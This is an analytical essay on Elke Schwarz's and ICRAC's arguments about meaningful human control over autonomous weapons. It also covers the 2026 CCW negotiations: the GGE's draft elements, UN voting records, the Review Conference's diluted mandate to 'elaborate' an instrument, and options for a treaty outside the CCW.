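If Schwarz is right, the effect of ICRAC's proposed treaty would depend on how strictly states define human control. A strict definition would in effect ban autonomous weapons, while a loose one would let an army put an operator in front of an approval button and declare the weapon compliant. *Beyond Anthropic’s Red Line* (2026), on the blog Opinio Juris, similarly warns that when software recommends targets, a person's "nominal input" can help to legitimise controversial weapons.

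The three conditions Schwarz read out for ICRAC in Geneva in August 2018 are strict because they require real deliberation in every attack. A soldier who studies a target and then launches a guided missile could meet them. On the ICRC's blog, Schwarz doubted only that weapons whose software selects targets could do so, which doesn't contradict the statement in Geneva.

Schwarz also favours prohibition in her later writing. In their reply to Heller, she and Renic say that machines "must not be empowered with the human decision to identify specific targets". In her 2024 post, she asks for more attention to when and how not to use military AI. Guneysu (2026), who builds on *Crimes of Dispassion*, goes further, writing that systematic killing is unavoidable "barring a total ban" on lethal autonomous weapons. Schwarz and Renic say only that anyone who wants to humanise war should look elsewhere.

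Defensive weapons complicate this reading. The ICRAC working paper by Amoroso and Tamburrini would let Phalanx operate under human supervision, but Schwarz uses Phalanx as an example of a system that is very difficult to control once activated. Her second argument hardly applies to it, because Phalanx shoots at missiles and does not need to classify anyone as an enemy. States could permit it for that reason, but they would have to stop describing the supervision as meaningful human control.

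Her first argument raises a bigger difficulty because it also covers systems outside the usual definition of autonomous weapons. If software produces the targets and a person approves one every 45 seconds, a ban on weapons that attack without human intervention would not apply. A state could even comply with the ban by adding that approval step. Addressing Schwarz's concerns therefore also requires rules on targeting software, which ICRAC had begun to ask for by 2025.

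Schwarz's statements about a treaty are more cautious than her arguments. In 2018 she called meaningful human control "a valuable concept for the advancement of a legislative framework". In the *Computer Weekly* interview, she said that the countries most likely to be targets should have a large say, and reported that most of them want a legal framework to ban or heavily regulate autonomous weapons. She was describing their position, though she was plainly sympathetic to it. In December 2024 she wrote that UN Secretary-General António Guterres was "absolutely right" that the time to act on these weapons was now.

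In *Beyond Law*, published by Just Security in October 2024, she and Renic also argue that law alone is not enough, because legal compliance is only the minimum armies owe civilians. They use the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as an example of how law improves. Landmines were no more harmful in the 1990s than before, but moral attitudes had changed, and a well-organised campaign took advantage of the change. This is encouraging for a group like ICRAC, though it also suggests that a treaty will come late and require moral pressure.

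She came closest to discussing the treaty itself in February 2026, during a dispute between the US Department of Defense and the AI company Anthropic, which refused to let its model Claude direct fully autonomous weapons. Dorsey, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails*, warned that if the company gave way, "momentum toward a legally binding instrument could stall", which implies that they wanted it to continue. But they recommended clearer contracts, legal reviews of weapons, better governance inside AI companies, more scrutiny of targeting software, and continued UN talks to clarify standards of human control. Two weeks later, Varella (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, quoted the article in support of an explicit call to negotiate a treaty, which the article itself had not made.

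## How far has the call for a binding treaty got?

States have not begun to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. A large majority say they want one, and in September 2026 the GGE agreed on elements it could contain. But on 21 November 2026 the CCW's Seventh Review Conference asked the GGE only to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, and left open whether it would be legally binding. Treaty supporters can wait for that work to finish or try another route, probably without the United States and Russia.

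### What the treaty would contain

Stop Killer Robots wants a treaty to ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and weapons that target people. The treaty would also require states to keep a person in control of all other autonomous weapons. The ICRC's similar proposal would ban anti-personnel systems and systems whose operators cannot predict the result of using force, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). ICRAC took much the same position in New York in May 2025, when Asaro accepted supervised attacks on tanks but ruled out automated attacks on people.

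The two bans would cover different weapons. A gun that fires at anyone who enters a marked field targets people, but may be entirely predictable. A drone that attacks only tanks may still be unpredictable if its software keeps learning after launch.

The text that the GGE adopted by consensus on 4 September 2026 contains many of the duties but lacks the ban on targeting people. *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a Japanese news report, summarises the main elements. Under the text, militaries should keep the weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and be able to stop the weapons where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias. Responsibility for using the weapons cannot pass to a machine.

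The text excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, so it probably does not cover the rapid approvals of recommended targets that worry Schwarz.

In August, before the GGE finished, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) noted that the draft omitted both a ban on targeting people and a rule limiting attacks to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The rule had appeared in the December 2025 version. The ICRC gave the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use. An army could lawfully attack the bus while it carried soldiers, but a weapon launched then might strike after they had left.

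Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also asked for a ban on targeting people, but said this could wait for negotiations and that the priority was to adopt the draft without weakening it. That did not fully succeed. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later told the Review Conference that the final text lacked a ban on unpredictable weapons despite wide support for one, and that the GGE had mostly reaffirmed general principles of humanitarian law.

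### How many states want a treaty?

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023:

| Year | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 |

Support has barely changed, but the resolutions have become more demanding. The 2023 resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views, while the resolution of 29 October 2026 urged CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions and against the next two. Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea also voted against the 2026 resolution, and China abstained.

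Countries can vote for a resolution without committing to a treaty, so the campaign keeps its own counts of support. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026) counted 130 countries that supported a binding instrument. More than 70, including 66 CCW members, had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the GGE's text. Halfway through the Review Conference, the coalition's *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gave another count. JURIST describes the 98 as "supporting or open to" negotiating one, which is slightly weaker than the headline.

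States struggled to agree even on the GGE's non-binding elements. In March its chair, Robert in den Bosch, said states would realistically miss UN Secretary-General António Guterres's 2026 deadline for a treaty, ThePrint reported. On the last day of the September session, Turkey put on record that nothing in the report required states to share source code or training data, according to a UN transcript. The chair then "stopped the clock", a diplomatic practice for continuing past a deadline, and called delegates back at 7.30 pm to finish.

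### The Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November with several proposals for what the GGE should do next. 日本時事新聞 compared them with the mandate that states eventually adopted:

| Proposal | What the GGE would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | a non-binding document | first version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | a new protocol | draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
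| Proposal before the conference | a new protocol | draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Adopted mandate | an instrument of undecided legal status | report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and states never adopted it. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued informally (Stanciuc (2026), in *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). The proposal for a protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. Løvold followed how delegates then weakened it:

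- **Thursday evening.** Every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed text. The alternatives included "consider and formulate" for "negotiate" and "instrument or instruments" for "protocol".
- **Friday afternoon.** A new version called for negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Nobody seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
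- **Friday night.** It became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions "with the presumption of a protocol", and then an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
- **About 2.00 on Saturday.** States would "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Whether it would be binding was now open.
- **By 3.30.** "Elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

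The alternative wording that appeared on Thursday, "consider and formulate", came from the GGE's 2023 mandate, which a report by the CCW (2025) quotes. Delegates who preferred that wording were in effect asking to continue as before.

日本時事新聞 checked the result against the final document that the UN's disarmament office posted as the adopted version. The document does not use the word "negotiate". The GGE is to draw up an instrument, without prejudging its nature, on how humanitarian law applies to these weapons and how to implement it. It will also consider whether that law needs codifying or developing, and recommend whether states should adopt the instrument as a binding protocol. It meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027, and reports to the CCW's members in 2028.

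This is some progress, because the GGE now has to write an instrument instead of a list of elements. Switzerland, which chaired the conference, called it a "significant step forward". Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be half full or half empty (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). The GGE must still adopt its report by consensus, so Russia or the United States could block even a recommendation for a protocol. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate".

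Russia was the most obstructive state, but Stanciuc reports that two EU diplomats told Politico the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also opposed binding rules. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument". Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria made concessions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

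China's position is less clear. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, lists China among the states that supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. That would set China apart from the United States and Russia, but the account is second-hand, and China had abstained in New York three weeks earlier.

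### Is existing law enough?

The United States argued in a working paper of 4 November that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. It preferred a non-binding document, which states could apply at once without ratifying it and revise as the technology changed. It also said that autonomy, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia also argued that existing humanitarian law already governs these weapons, according to JURIST. In an earlier paper, Russia had said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

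They are right that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. An attack that cannot distinguish civilians from combatants is unlawful whatever weapon is used, and much of the GGE's text repeats such rules. Flexibility also matters for software that needs frequent updates, though a treaty could set general principles and leave technical details to guidance, as Asaro suggested in 2019.

Most governments at the conference replied that states had not designed the laws of war for automated targeting decisions. Part of the problem is control, because users of an autonomous weapon probably won't know who or what it will strike, or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The law requires commanders to judge whether an attack is lawful, but they may not have the facts to do so.

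This is most serious when the weapon targets people. The law protects a soldier who is wounded or surrendering, and that protection may begin seconds before the weapon strikes. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not carry a significant risk of violations. Existing law leaves commanders to assess that risk for each attack, whereas a ban would prohibit the weapon before anyone built it. The ICRC also worries that police forces would acquire such weapons and use them outside armed conflict, where the rules on killing are stricter.

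Accountability is harder to fix, because the GGE's rule that responsibility cannot pass to a machine does not settle which person is responsible. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. If software mistakes a farmer for a fighter, the programmer, the commander and the operator may all have had neither. A court might then convict none of them, although their state could still owe compensation. A treaty would have to assign specific duties to specific people, such as testing the weapon or limiting its area of operation, so that a court could determine who had neglected them.

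States have also added a specific ban to general rules before. In 1995 they banned blinding lasers, even though weapons that cause unnecessary suffering were already unlawful. But armies lost little by giving up those lasers, whereas several military powers expect a lot from autonomous weapons.

### Schwarz's verdict and the routes outside the CCW

Løvold quotes Schwarz as calling the November decision a "damp squib outcome that threatens human control and human life" and saying that it "calls into question the viability of the current negotiating framework". He identifies her as Professor of Political Theory at Queen Mary University of London and does not mention ICRAC, so the comment is evidence of her own view, not of a committee position.

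In the words quoted, she doesn't say what should replace the framework or that states should leave the CCW. Løvold himself concludes that states serious about protecting people will have to pursue rules elsewhere.

One option, which Stop Killer Robots put forward in August, is a majority procedure in Article 8 of the CCW. A state or group of states proposes a protocol in writing, the Secretary-General asks all members for their views, and if at least 65 agree, he must convene a negotiating conference open to every state. The coalition had already counted 66 members ready to negotiate on the GGE's text, though some may be unwilling to bypass the consensus rule. Russia could also argue that it can still block the result, because Article 8 requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which they adopted by consensus in 1980.

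The General Assembly offers a clearer way to avoid a veto because it can start negotiations by majority vote. It did so for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined. Willing states could also hold their own conference, as they did for the treaties on landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Either route could be fast. According to Bot Mutiny, Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions and nuclear treaties, told the Guardian that states can negotiate a treaty within 15 months.

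The main objection is that the treaty would not bind the states most likely to use the weapons. 日本時事新聞 argues that the treaty would limit Japan while leaving weapons in neighbouring countries unregulated. Even states that join a treaty may later reconsider. ThePrint notes that several European countries have recently withdrawn from the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia.

Neither a CCW protocol nor a separate treaty would bind Russia or the United States unless they chose to join it. By May 2026, only 111 of the 128 states in the convention had joined its protocol on blinding lasers. Staying in the CCW keeps the military powers in the negotiations, where they may help write rules they can later accept. It also lets them remove rules they dislike, probably including a ban on targeting people. A separate treaty could include that ban and might make the weapons less acceptable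 even to states that don't join, but that effect would take years and is uncertain.

Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* criticises the debate for treating a binding treaty as the only question. The GGE could write practical guidance with the military powers while other states negotiate a treaty, although reluctant governments might then cite the guidance as a reason not to join. A new forum could also cover more than autonomous weapons. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) warned that states may be missing a chance to connect talks on autonomous weapons with wider discussions of military AI, which include the targeting software that Schwarz and ICRAC worry about.
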